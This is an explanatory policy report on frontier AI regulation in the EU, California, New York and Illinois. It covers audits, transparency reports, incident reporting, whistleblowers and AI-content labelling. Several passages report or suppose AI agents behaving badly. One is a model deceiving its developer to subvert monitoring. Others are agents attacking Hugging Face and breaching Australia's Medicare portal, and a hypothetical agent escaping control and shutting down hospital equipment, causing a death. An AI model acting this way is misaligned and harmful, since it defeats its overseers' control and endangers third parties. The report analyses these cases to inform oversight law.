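A one-week evaluation does not automatically break the Code, which gives 20 business days only as an example of an appropriate period. But a week is a quarter of that time, and evaluators can rarely design a new test or rerun a failed one in a week. Charnock and colleagues relied on public information from before 2026, so access may have improved since.

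Evaluators' access after release must be free of charge and must cover the most capable version on the market and a version with the fewest safeguards. A signatory may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its rules on disclosing flaws, and those rules can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days (about six weeks).

### The Illinois audit

Illinois legislators passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with Section 10 of the law. Section 10 contains the duties to publish and follow a framework, issue transparency reports, send the state summaries of risk from internal use, and avoid misleading statements.

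The audit does not cover the sections on incident reports and whistleblowers, so a developer that failed to report an incident could still get a clean audit. However, the developer's framework has to describe how it responds to incidents, and a determined auditor could use that requirement to raise the matter.

The Illinois General Assembly requires an auditor to follow generally accepted auditing standards and to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier safety. It did not create a licence for auditors, and an accounting firm that had hired a few safety researchers for an earlier project could probably qualify.

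The developer and the auditor must not have a financial interest in each other. The developer can pay for the audit, but the payment must not depend on the result. The law does not define "financial interest". The term clearly covers an auditor that owns shares in the developer. It is less clear whether it covers a firm that earns $1 million from the audit and $10 million from advising the same developer on its computer systems, because the law expressly permits a developer to pay the auditor for "its services".

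Auditors get access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can impose strict security, such as making auditors read documents on its premises without taking notes.

In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10, describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls. The report must also list the people who did the audit, any conflicts of interest, and the information they reviewed. The lead auditor must sign it.

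The law doesn't define substantial compliance. Suppose the developer whose framework promises two weeks of red-teaming releases four models in a year and red-teams one of them for only one week. The auditor might reasonably conclude that the developer has substantially complied overall, but would probably have to list the short test as a material deviation. The Attorney General could then sue, because the penalty provision covers any failure by a developer to follow its own framework and does not contain the word "substantially". A favourable conclusion therefore does not protect the developer from a lawsuit. An unfavourable conclusion is not itself a violation and does not stop a release.

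Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website, and send that copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The developer may redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. The law sets no deadline for the auditor to finish the report.

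The state can request the report, but the developer may redact that version too, so officials may be unable to tell whether a redaction covers a trade secret or an embarrassing finding. The law exempts unredacted copies from public records requests, so legislators seem to have expected the state to get one sometimes, perhaps through a lawsuit.

The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) calls the audit "a significant new obligation with no analog in California or New York law". SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to describe in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and to disclose in their transparency reports how far third-party evaluators were involved. A developer that used none could apparently comply by saying so, but a developer that promises an outside evaluation in its framework must arrange one.

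### The argument over mandatory audits

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that audits are needed because outsiders cannot judge a company's safety from public documents, since many of the important details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. In finance and consumer products, independent experts see the confidential material and publish a conclusion that others can rely on. The paper's argument is not wrong just because several of its many authors have an interest in more of this work, as employees of organisations that evaluate AI models.

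The paper's recommendations for speeding up adoption concern insurance and government purchasing, and it does not rest its case on a general legal duty. The argument for a legal duty is that a company with something to hide is the least likely to volunteer for an audit. The American state laws strengthen this argument because they require a company to follow its framework, and without an auditor the Attorney General may learn of a breach only from a whistleblower or after an accident.

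There may be too few qualified auditors. The Code exempts companies that can't find an evaluator, so its drafters evidently expected a shortage. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and specialist endorsements, and suggest that small organisations combine their expertise or subcontract. Demand is also limited, because only a few companies are large frontier developers. Accreditation would make good auditors easier to recognise, but it would not quickly train more of them. Brundage and colleagues also propose a cooling-off period for people who move between AI companies and auditors, which would worsen the shortage at first because many people with the right skills work at AI companies.

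Critics also object that the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. Illinois bans tying an auditor's pay to the result, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient, and a developer that dislikes one report can hire someone else for the next. Brundage and colleagues accept that this is a real danger. They recommend disclosure of auditors' financial relationships, standard contract terms that prevent companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Illinois already has part of an alternative, since its emergency management agency charges large developers fees to cover the cost of administering the law. Legislators could let the agency use such fees to hire the auditors itself.

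The most serious objection is that auditors may check paperwork and miss the danger. The company described earlier set its biological threshold so high that no model would reach it for years. It would still pass an Illinois audit if it had measured its model against that threshold and recorded the result. The audit would be useful for catching skipped or shortened tests, but it would reveal little about whether the model was safe.

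In reply, Brundage and colleagues propose a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of American listed companies. The new body could revoke the accreditation of an auditor who merely ticked boxes. This would deter careless work, but the auditor in the example has done everything the law requires, so better supervision would not help.

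Their other reply is to widen the audit, so that auditors choose their own tests and judge a company against industry best practice as well as its own policies. They define four AI Assurance Levels, from limited checks that rely heavily on the company's information to an audit thorough enough to rule out serious deception by the company. They recommend the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI, and the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The top two are not yet feasible. This reply answers the objection, but the audit would be much broader than the one in Illinois. It would combine the work of the auditor and the evaluator, and it would need agreed standards of good practice.

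An annual audit can also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an audit's findings should lapse when the facts behind them change, and that a major release or serious incident should trigger a new review. Under the Illinois law, a developer could get a clean report in March and release a much stronger model in April without needing a new audit until the following year.

### California's proposal for embedded evaluators

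AB 1, a California bill that would amend SB 53, would place outside assessors inside frontier AI companies. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced it on 7 December 2026 with two advocacy groups, Secure AI Project and Encode AI, as co-sponsors, according to her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), who supports the bill, reports in *RTFB*, a detailed reading of it, that state Attorney General Rob Bonta is also a formal co-sponsor.

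AB 1 calls the outsiders "embedded evaluators", while *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) calls them auditors. An outsider who is present while a company tests a model could, in principle, both evaluate and audit. In the red-teaming example, an embedded evaluator could object when the developer stopped the test, instead of finding out months later. But someone who spends every day with a company's engineers may come to share their view of what is safe enough.

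The bill would also strengthen enforcement and treat recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, as a catastrophic risk. It is still a proposal, and even Mowshowitz expects legislators to fix technical problems in the text. If it passes with the currently proposed compute threshold of 10^25 operations, California's law would cover the hypothetical Claude model trained with 6 x 10^25 operations, which it does not cover now.

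## Publishing safety information and reporting to governments

An auditor or evaluator sees a developer's test results under a confidentiality agreement. Everyone else depends on what the developer publishes or tells the authorities. The American state laws rely heavily on developers publishing information on their websites. In the EU, developers give most safety information to the AI Office in confidence, and the main document that every GPAI provider must publish is about training data.

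### The transparency report

In California, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Under SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, a developer with revenue below $500 million has to include only its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions. It does not have to disclose whether it tested the model.

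A large frontier developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and anything else it did to follow its frontier AI framework. Leading companies already publish a system card with each major model, describing what the model can do and how they tested it. A system card that contains the required items counts as the report.

The New York and Illinois laws contain the same list. The Illinois law also requires large developers to provide the summaries in a machine-readable format, to make their claims easier to verify. It does not specify a format or a common set of fields, so two companies could publish machine-readable descriptions of their tests that no program can compare.

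It is unclear how much a summary has to reveal. In the hypothetical biology study described earlier, the fully prepared model raised novices' success rate by 24 percentage points, and filters reduced that increase to 7 points. The developer might publish both figures, or it might write only that it tested for biological risk, added safeguards and judged the remaining risk acceptable. SB 53 requires a summary of the results as well as of the assessments, so the Attorney General could argue that a conclusion without findings is not enough. But the statute doesn't mention scores, sample sizes or methods, and the developer could reply that it summarised what it concluded.

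The developer also helps determine what counts as a substantial modification, because its framework must describe how it makes that judgement. Suppose it releases a model in June with a full report, then in September trains the model further with reinforcement learning, which doubles its score on hacking tasks. If the framework defines a substantial modification by test scores, a new report is due. If the framework refers only to new pre-training runs, the developer has a good argument that no new report is required.

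California does not require the company to send the state a copy. New York's amended act (New York State Senate, 2026) allows the state's office to adopt rules that make developers send the office their frameworks, or that add reporting or publication duties, for example on what happened after an incident.

### Redactions and misleading statements

In all three states, a developer may make necessary redactions to its published documents on the same grounds that apply to Illinois audit reports, such as protecting trade secrets and public safety. It does not need an official's approval first, but it must explain each redaction and keep the full text for five years.

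Some redactions are easy to defend, such as removing an explanation of how a model helped a novice past a particular difficulty in growing a pathogen. Redacting the 24-point figure is harder to defend. The developer could claim that criminals would use the number to decide which model is worth attacking. The Attorney General could answer that "necessary" is a strict standard and that nobody could learn how to make a weapon from a score. Because the company has to keep the original, a court could compare the two versions.

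The ban on materially false or misleading statements covers anything a frontier developer says about catastrophic risk from its frontier models or how it manages that risk, whether or not the statement appears in these documents. For a large developer, it also covers statements about whether the company follows its framework. A misleading claim in an interview or a presentation to investors could therefore break the law.

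A statement is exempt only if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. For example, a chief executive might announce that a red team attacked the safeguards for two weeks when the team stopped after one. If this was an honest mistake, she made the statement in good faith, but whether it was reasonable depends on what she relied on. A written report from the safety team would probably be enough, but a guess based on the original schedule would not.

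### Framework changes that developers leave out

Few people compare a new safety framework with the old one line by line, so most rely on the developer's own account of what changed. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how complete these accounts are. Zhu collected the published versions of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions. For each material change, Zhu checked whether someone who read only the developer's account would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

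Developers had published an account of the changes for eight of the twelve pairs. The other four pairs were all xAI's. The accounts did not identify 252 of the 392 material changes in the eight pairs, or 64%. That share falls to 30% if vague pointers count, such as a statement that safeguard requirements had become less prescriptive.

Excluding new commitments, 75% of the material changes to the frameworks weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Developers did not identify 70% of the changes that weakened commitments, compared with 52% of those that strengthened them. For example, OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". The next version left outside evaluation to the company's discretion, and none of the twelve items in its changelog mentioned this.

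A serious limitation of the study is that language models did the first coding and the reliability checks, and only Zhu coded the changes by hand. Two other models' coding closely matched Zhu's on which changes were material, but matched it less well on whether a developer had announced them. But on a sample of fifty, their coding gave unidentified shares of 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58%, so the main finding does not seem to depend much on who did the coding.

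Zhu measured how developers describe their revisions and did not check whether their frameworks cover the ten topics in SB 53. The results still matter for the law. California requires a developer to publish a justification with a modified framework, but a company can explain why it made a change without listing everything it changed. The EU's Code of Practice asks for a changelog that states how and why the framework changed, which a company can also write in general terms. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change and its direction. This would take little work, because the developer has both versions and presumably knows what it meant to change.

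There is no sign yet that SB 53 has improved these accounts. The unidentified share was 60% for revisions completed before the law took effect and 67% for later ones, but these figures come from only three and five pairs, respectively. The Attorney General might use the ban on misleading statements against a developer that described its new safeguards at length but left out the ones it had dropped. The developer would reply that it had hidden nothing, because it had published the whole framework.

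### The EU's summary of training content

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires every provider of general-purpose AI models, frontier or not, to publish a summary of the content used for training. The summary is mainly for copyright holders and people whose personal data the provider may have used, and it contains little information about whether a model is dangerous.

Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, providers describe the model, list their data sources (such as public datasets, licensed data, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data) and explain how they respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* notes that the Commission will not audit the content, though it can act on complaints or alerts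 from its scientific panel.

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) is the most systematic study of how companies meet a statutory disclosure duty. It assesses these summaries using 242 checks based on the template, weighted by importance. One evaluator scores each check as 1, 0.5 or 0, and a second verifies the scores. Each summary receives a grade for transparency, based on how clear, complete, consistent and correct it is, and a grade for usefulness, based on how easily people can find and understand it.

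In January 2026, more than five months after the duty began to apply, the three researchers found no summary from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. They found four summaries from smaller developers and a similar document from Microsoft that did not say whether it was meant to meet the duty.

Many more companies published summaries around 2 August 2026, when the AI Office's enforcement powers began. Five days later, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported 39 summaries assessed and 20 missing. Blankvoort and Pandit work at the lab. By early December, the lab's running tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries found and 46 missing. If each summary covers one model, companies had published about two-thirds of the expected summaries in August and a slightly smaller share in December.

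The lab had graded 64 of the 80. Small open developers did best, and the leading companies mostly got a C or C+ for transparency.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
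| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

Most providers said they used Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, but did not say which of its dated versions. Under the template, providers are supposed to say which domains they scraped, but in August the lab found none that named specific websites. A newspaper cannot tell from such a summary whether a model was trained on its articles.

A low grade does not prove a breach, because the researchers counted optional fields as mandatory in order to reward fuller summaries. The list of missing summaries is preliminary and may include lawful omissions. For example, OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. This could be lawful if Sol is a version of Luna.

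California has required similar disclosures since January 2026 under a separate law, AB 2013. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) reports that OpenAI published a short document of general descriptions, Anthropic published the most detailed one, and xAI sued to block the law. Neither law has yet overcome the industry's reluctance to disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that training data and training compute are among the topics companies disclose least about.

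### What Washington collected under Executive Order 14110

The US federal government once required companies to report their test results under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, including the power to demand information from companies.

The order directed the Department of Commerce to require reports from companies developing or planning to develop "dual-use foundation models". It set a provisional reporting threshold of 10^26 training operations, the figure the state laws later adopted, and a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

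Companies had to report their training activities, who owned and held the model weights, how they protected the weights, and the results of red-team tests. Until NIST issued guidance on red-teaming, companies had to report any test of certain dangers, such as whether a model made biological weapons easier to develop, found and exploited software flaws, or could replicate itself. Because the duty applied during development, the government could have learned of a bad result before release.

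In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make the reporting quarterly. Companies would have notified the Bureau of covered work under way or planned for the next six months, and then answered its questions. The Bureau never finalised the rule, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

No US law now requires developers to routinely give the federal government raw test results, although an agency could subpoena them in an investigation. In June 2026, Trump signed an order that set up a government review process for new frontier models, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the process as voluntary. Pre-release testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation also requires the companies' agreement.

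### What authorities receive now

The AI Office receives the most detailed information. A signatory to the Code sends it a Model Report describing the model's design, abilities and intended behaviour. In the report, the signatory explains how it identified and tested each systemic risk, which safeguards it chose, and why it decided to release the model. It also includes any reports from outside evaluators and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

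Signatories send the Model Report unredacted unless national security law requires redactions. For their most capable models, they normally update the report at least every six months. They publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

A provider that did not sign the Code must still keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. For a model with systemic risk, the documentation includes the training compute, the origin of the data, the evaluation results and a description of any adversarial testing. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists requests for information and documentation among the AI Office's powers.

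American states receive much less. A large frontier developer sends them summaries of the risk from internal use of its models, normally every quarter. Any other schedule needs the state agency's agreement in New York and Illinois, but not in California. Assessments of a model's risk to the outside world appear only in the published transparency report.

In the biology example, the AI Office would see the 12-point, 24-point and 7-point results, the methods behind them and some of the model's answers. California would have whatever the company published on its website, and a separate summary if the company had assessed the risks of using the model internally. The federal government would have no right to anything more.

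The statutes do not specify what a summary of internal risks must cover. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that it cover the model's capabilities, how staff use the model, the safety measures and the company's governance. New York's office could turn such a list into a rule, but California's statute gives its Office of Emergency Services no comparable general power.

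Partnership on AI's *A Progress Report on Post-Deployment Governance Practices* argues that recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly favour confidential disclosure, which cannot create the trust that public information does. Confidentiality lets a company give a regulator details that would help an attacker or a competitor if published. But the regulator then has to understand those details without help from outside researchers, who might have spotted a weak test.

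### What counts as an incident

Under Article 55 of the AI Act, the provider of a model with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches and sets a reporting deadline, in days, for each kind of incident.

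California, New York and Illinois require reports of a "critical safety incident", which means any of the following:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury; or
- a frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

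In the three states, deception by the model is the only incident developers must report before anyone has suffered harm. If a foreign intelligence agency copied the weights of the most capable American model and nobody got hurt, none of the three would require the developer to report the theft. A signatory to the European Code would have to report it within five days.

The definition also has a narrow exclusion for deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of hacking skill, so the exclusion would probably not cover any deception of OpenAI's monitoring during that test. The company could still argue that the deception did not demonstrate a materially greater catastrophic risk.

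### One incident under four sets of rules

At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, staff at a large frontier developer read logs showing that one of its agents had escaped the company's control, broken into a Dublin hospital's network and shut down equipment. One patient has died and others are in danger, but the hospital can restore its systems. The developer has signed the Code, sells the model in Europe and operates it in all three states. (The case is hypothetical.)

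The death makes this a critical safety incident under the three states' laws, whose definitions do not depend on where the harm happens. In Europe it counts as both a cyberattack and a fatal incident, so the shorter of the Code's two deadlines applies.

| Rule | Recipient | Time allowed | Latest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois, imminent danger to life | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours | Tuesday 2 March, 9 a.m. |
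| New York RAISE Act | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. |
| Illinois SB 315 | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | 72 hours | Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. |
| EU Code, cyberattack | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 5 days (120 hours) | Saturday 6 March |
| EU Code, death | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 10 days (240 hours) | Thursday 11 March |
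| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days (360 hours) | Tuesday 16 March |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | No fixed time |

If the hospital could not restore its systems, the disruption might count as irreversible, and the Code's limit would be two days.

The reporting periods also start at different moments. If the logs are only partial evidence that the agent was responsible, the company might take ten days to confirm it. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours begin once the developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, which might still be Monday morning. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, so the company could claim that it did so on 11 March, which would move the deadline to 26 March. Under the Code, the period starts when the company becomes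 aware of its model's involvement, and it is enough to suspect that involvement is reasonably likely.

A state report can be brief. It must give the date, explain why the event qualifies and describe it in "a short and plain statement". California and New York also ask whether the incident involved internal use. In all three states, the developer may amend the report later but does not have to. The Code, however, requires updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. Ziosi and colleagues say California must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, but a few sentences on the hospital would not tell an official how the agent escaped.

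The public will see only anonymised incident totals, which California's Office of Emergency Services must publish every year from January 2027. Because there are so few frontier developers, readers may be able to guess which company had an incident, and the office may leave out useful detail to prevent this.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian portal for data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

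California's incident rules were in force in June, but the breach was probably not reportable under them. Its effects were minor, so it falls outside every part of the definition that requires harm. It would qualify only if the agent had also deceived OpenAI to get around the company's controls and had demonstrated a materially greater catastrophic risk. The New York and Illinois rules had not taken effect. Their 72-hour limit would not have changed whether the breach was reportable, because they use the same definition.

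OpenAI has signed the EU Code, which requires signatories to report a serious cyberattack within five days. Breaking into a national health-data system seems serious, even if the agent did little there, though OpenAI could cite the prime minister's view of the effects to argue otherwise. If the breach qualified and OpenAI knew of it in June, it should have reported the breach to the AI Office by early July.

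That report would not necessarily have reached Australia. Neither the AI Act nor the Code expressly requires a provider whose model has broken into a system to tell the system's owner or a government outside the EU. The American laws have the same gap. The 24-hour notice could go to a foreign police force, but only when a critical safety incident puts lives at imminent risk. New York's office is allowed but not required to pass reports to "other governmental entities", which might include foreign governments.

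Reporting deadlines depend on what the developer knows, so if OpenAI discovered the breach only in September, none of them would have led to an earlier report. A company can also miss a deadline, as the Commission says OpenAI did after its models reached RubyGems in May. A duty to notify the victim promptly would have helped Australia more than a shorter deadline for reporting to the EU or California.

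### Employees who report

When a developer doesn't report an incident, its employees may be the only other people who know about it. Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law offers no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

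SB 53 forbids frontier developers from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or certain managers and colleagues. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

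SB 53's whistleblower protections are limited to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher clearly qualifies, but a salesperson who overhears that the company cut a test short probably doesn't. That salesperson would have to rely on California's older whistleblower law, which protects employees who report violations of any statute.

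Illinois copied most of these rules but made a drafting error. The Act exempts whistleblowers' reports from public records requests if they are made "under Section 30", but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. New York dropped its whistleblower provisions from the final RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, so employees there depend on the state's general labour law. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the AI Office runs a channel for anonymous tips.

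## Marking and labelling AI-generated content

Most of the disclosures described so far help regulators and researchers judge a model. Labelling rules are for the people who see or hear what the model produces. They contain four duties that people often confuse:

- **Machine-readable mark:** the company behind a generator puts a signal in its output, such as a watermark or metadata, that software can detect.
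- **Visible label:** whoever publishes the content tells the audience that AI made or altered it.
- **Notice of interaction:** a chatbot or agent tells people that they are dealing with AI.
- **Detection tool:** the company behind the generator gives other people a way to check content for its marks.

An estate agent in Lyon might use a chatbot to answer customers and an image generator to make a damp flat look dry. EU law requires the chatbot's provider to ensure that customers are told they are talking to an AI. The image generator's provider must put a detectable mark on the picture to show that it is AI-generated. The estate agent must also label the picture, because it could mislead buyers about the flat.

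None of these duties depends on training compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) confirm that in the EU they apply to AI systems, not to the models inside them. A laboratory that supplies only a model for other firms to build products on does not have to mark anything, although the Commission encourages it to. The duties also cover open-source systems.

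### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

Paragraph 1 of the European Commission's *Article 50* requires providers to design interactive systems so that people "are informed that they are interacting with an AI system". The requirement doesn't apply where the use of AI is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", or to some systems that the law authorises for fighting crime.

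The European Commission reads "obvious" narrowly. A provider has to identify the system's likely users and judge whether the average one would have almost no doubt that it is AI. A coding assistant sold only to professional developers meets this test, but a helpdesk chatbot open to the public does not, because children and people who know little about AI may use it. On this reading, even a famous chatbot probably needs a notice, although most of its users know what it is.

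One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough, nor is calling the chatbot an "assistant". The Commission expects periodic reminders in riskier settings, such as AI companions and health advice.

### Marking what a system generates

Paragraph 2 requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to ensure that outputs are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or ...". According to the guidelines, a mark that nobody outside the company can detect does not meet this requirement.

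The technical solution must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. The provider may take account of cost and the "generally acknowledged state of the art", so it doesn't have to adopt the newest experimental watermark. The requirements for high-risk systems use the same phrase.

The duty does not apply where a system performs "an assistive function for standard editing" or doesn't substantially alter what the user gave it. The guidelines' examples show where the European Commission draws the line:

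| No mark needed | Mark needed |
|---|---|
| Correcting grammar and spelling | Rewriting a text so that its style, structure and meaning change |
| Translating a text | Summarising a text |
| Blurring faces | Replacing faces |
| Colouring a black-and-white photograph | Adding or removing people in a way that changes the meaning |
| Transcribing a conversation | Imitating a particular person's voice |

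Some of these choices are debatable. The guidelines treat translation as a minor alteration, although a model chooses every word of a translation and a poor translation can change the meaning of the original. They also exclude computer code, single words, and messages between machines that no person will see.

### Labelling deep fakes and public-interest text

Paragraph 4 applies to "deployers", the Act's term for people and organisations that use an AI system under their own authority. It does not apply to individuals acting in a purely personal capacity, so someone who makes a deep fake as a hobby and posts it on social media has no duty to label it. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that an influencer who regularly earns money from such videos must label them.

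A deployer must disclose that a deep fake "has been artificially generated or manipulated". The Act defines a deep fake as AI-generated or AI-altered image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. Content can meet this definition even if the deployer didn't intend to deceive anyone. For example, a clone of the voice of a podcast's regular presenter is a deep fake, but a depiction of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not.

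The guidelines interpret the Act's word "existing" broadly, to cover anything that could plausibly exist, so a photorealistic portrait of an invented woman can be a deep fake. This suits the purpose of the law, since a fake image of an invented person can deceive people as well as a fake image of a real one. But a court might read the word more literally.

If a deep fake is part of an "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous work", the deployer must still disclose it, but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The Commission wants the ordinary label on a video that is both satirical and informative.

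The same paragraph covers text published to inform the public "on matters of public interest", such as politics, health or consumer safety. It does not cover novels or most advertising copy. The text needs no label if someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it and either a person has reviewed it or an editor has exercised control over it. The review must deal with substance and include fact-checking, so a spell-check does not count.

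### What the transparency code adds

In June 2026, the Commission published a Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, separate from the code for general-purpose models. It is voluntary, but the Commission and the AI Board, a body of national representatives, have judged it an adequate way to show compliance. It had more than 180 signatories at the start of August, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

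The code has one section for providers and another for deployers. The European Commission's list (2026) has 95 signatories for the providers' section and 192 for the deployers' section, with many names on both. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the providers' section. Meta signed it although it refused to sign the code for general-purpose models. The list does not include xAI, Midjourney or DeepSeek.

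The law lets a provider rely on a single marking technique if it works well enough. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), however, signatories commit to using two layers for images, audio and video: digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark within the content. The requirements for text depend on its form and length.

| Output | Marks the code asks for |
|---|---|
| Image, audio or video | Signed metadata and a watermark |
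| Text in a file, such as a PDF or Word document | Signed metadata and a watermark |
| Loose text of more than 200 tokens, such as a chatbot's answer | A watermark |
| Text of under 200 tokens | None |

By signing, Anthropic committed to marking Claude's text in this way. A long answer in a chat window should carry a watermark, and a report that Claude saves as a Word file should also carry signed metadata. A 100-word reply will normally carry no mark, because it is shorter than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. Source code that Claude writes needs no mark either, because the guidelines exclude it.

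Signatories must also offer a free way to detect their marks, though they can restrict the detector for loose text to experts such as researchers and fact-checkers. When their systems transform someone else's content, signatories must keep any metadata marks they recognise, as far as technically feasible. Their terms of use must forbid users from deliberately removing marks. C2PA is an industry standard for recording a file's origin and edits. The IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for news media, considers it the only technology that meets the code's description of signed metadata.

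Deployers who sign promise to show a label by the time someone first sees or hears the content. In ordinary deep-fake videos, the label appears at the beginning, after interruptions and at regular intervals. Audio needs a short spoken disclaimer. A label that appears only in the end credits is not enough, even for a work of art.

The AI Office designed three icons for these labels. "AI GENERATED" is for content with no human-made elements or human editorial control apart from the prompt. "AI MODIFIED" is for human-made content partly altered with AI. The basic icon shows only the letters "AI" and can accompany a label in the deployer's own words. The icons are optional, and displaying one does not prove that the deployer has complied. In the Commission's user tests, people recognised the basic icon more easily when it came with text, according to CADE's *EU publishes icons for labelling AI-generated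 content*.

### California's AI Transparency Act

California's SB 942, which AB 853 amended in 2025, applies to anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in the state and has more than a million monthly visitors or users. It covers images, video and audio but not text, so a company whose chatbot produces only text has no duties under it.

A covered provider must put a "latent", or hidden, disclosure in everything its system creates or alters in these media. As far as technically feasible and reasonable, the disclosure must give the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, and a unique identifier. It must also be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible.

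The provider must also offer users a "manifest" disclosure, which people can see or hear, but this law does not require anyone to use it. In the example of the damp flat, a Californian estate agent could decline the visible label, and the picture would then have only the hidden one. Consumer-protection law might still forbid the deception.

The provider's detection tool must be free and public. A user can upload a file or give a web address, and the tool reports any provenance data it finds about the system, without revealing personal information about the creator. The tool only has to detect content from the provider's own system. If the provider licenses the system to another company, the contract must require that company to keep the disclosures working. If the provider learns that a licensee has disabled them, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours.

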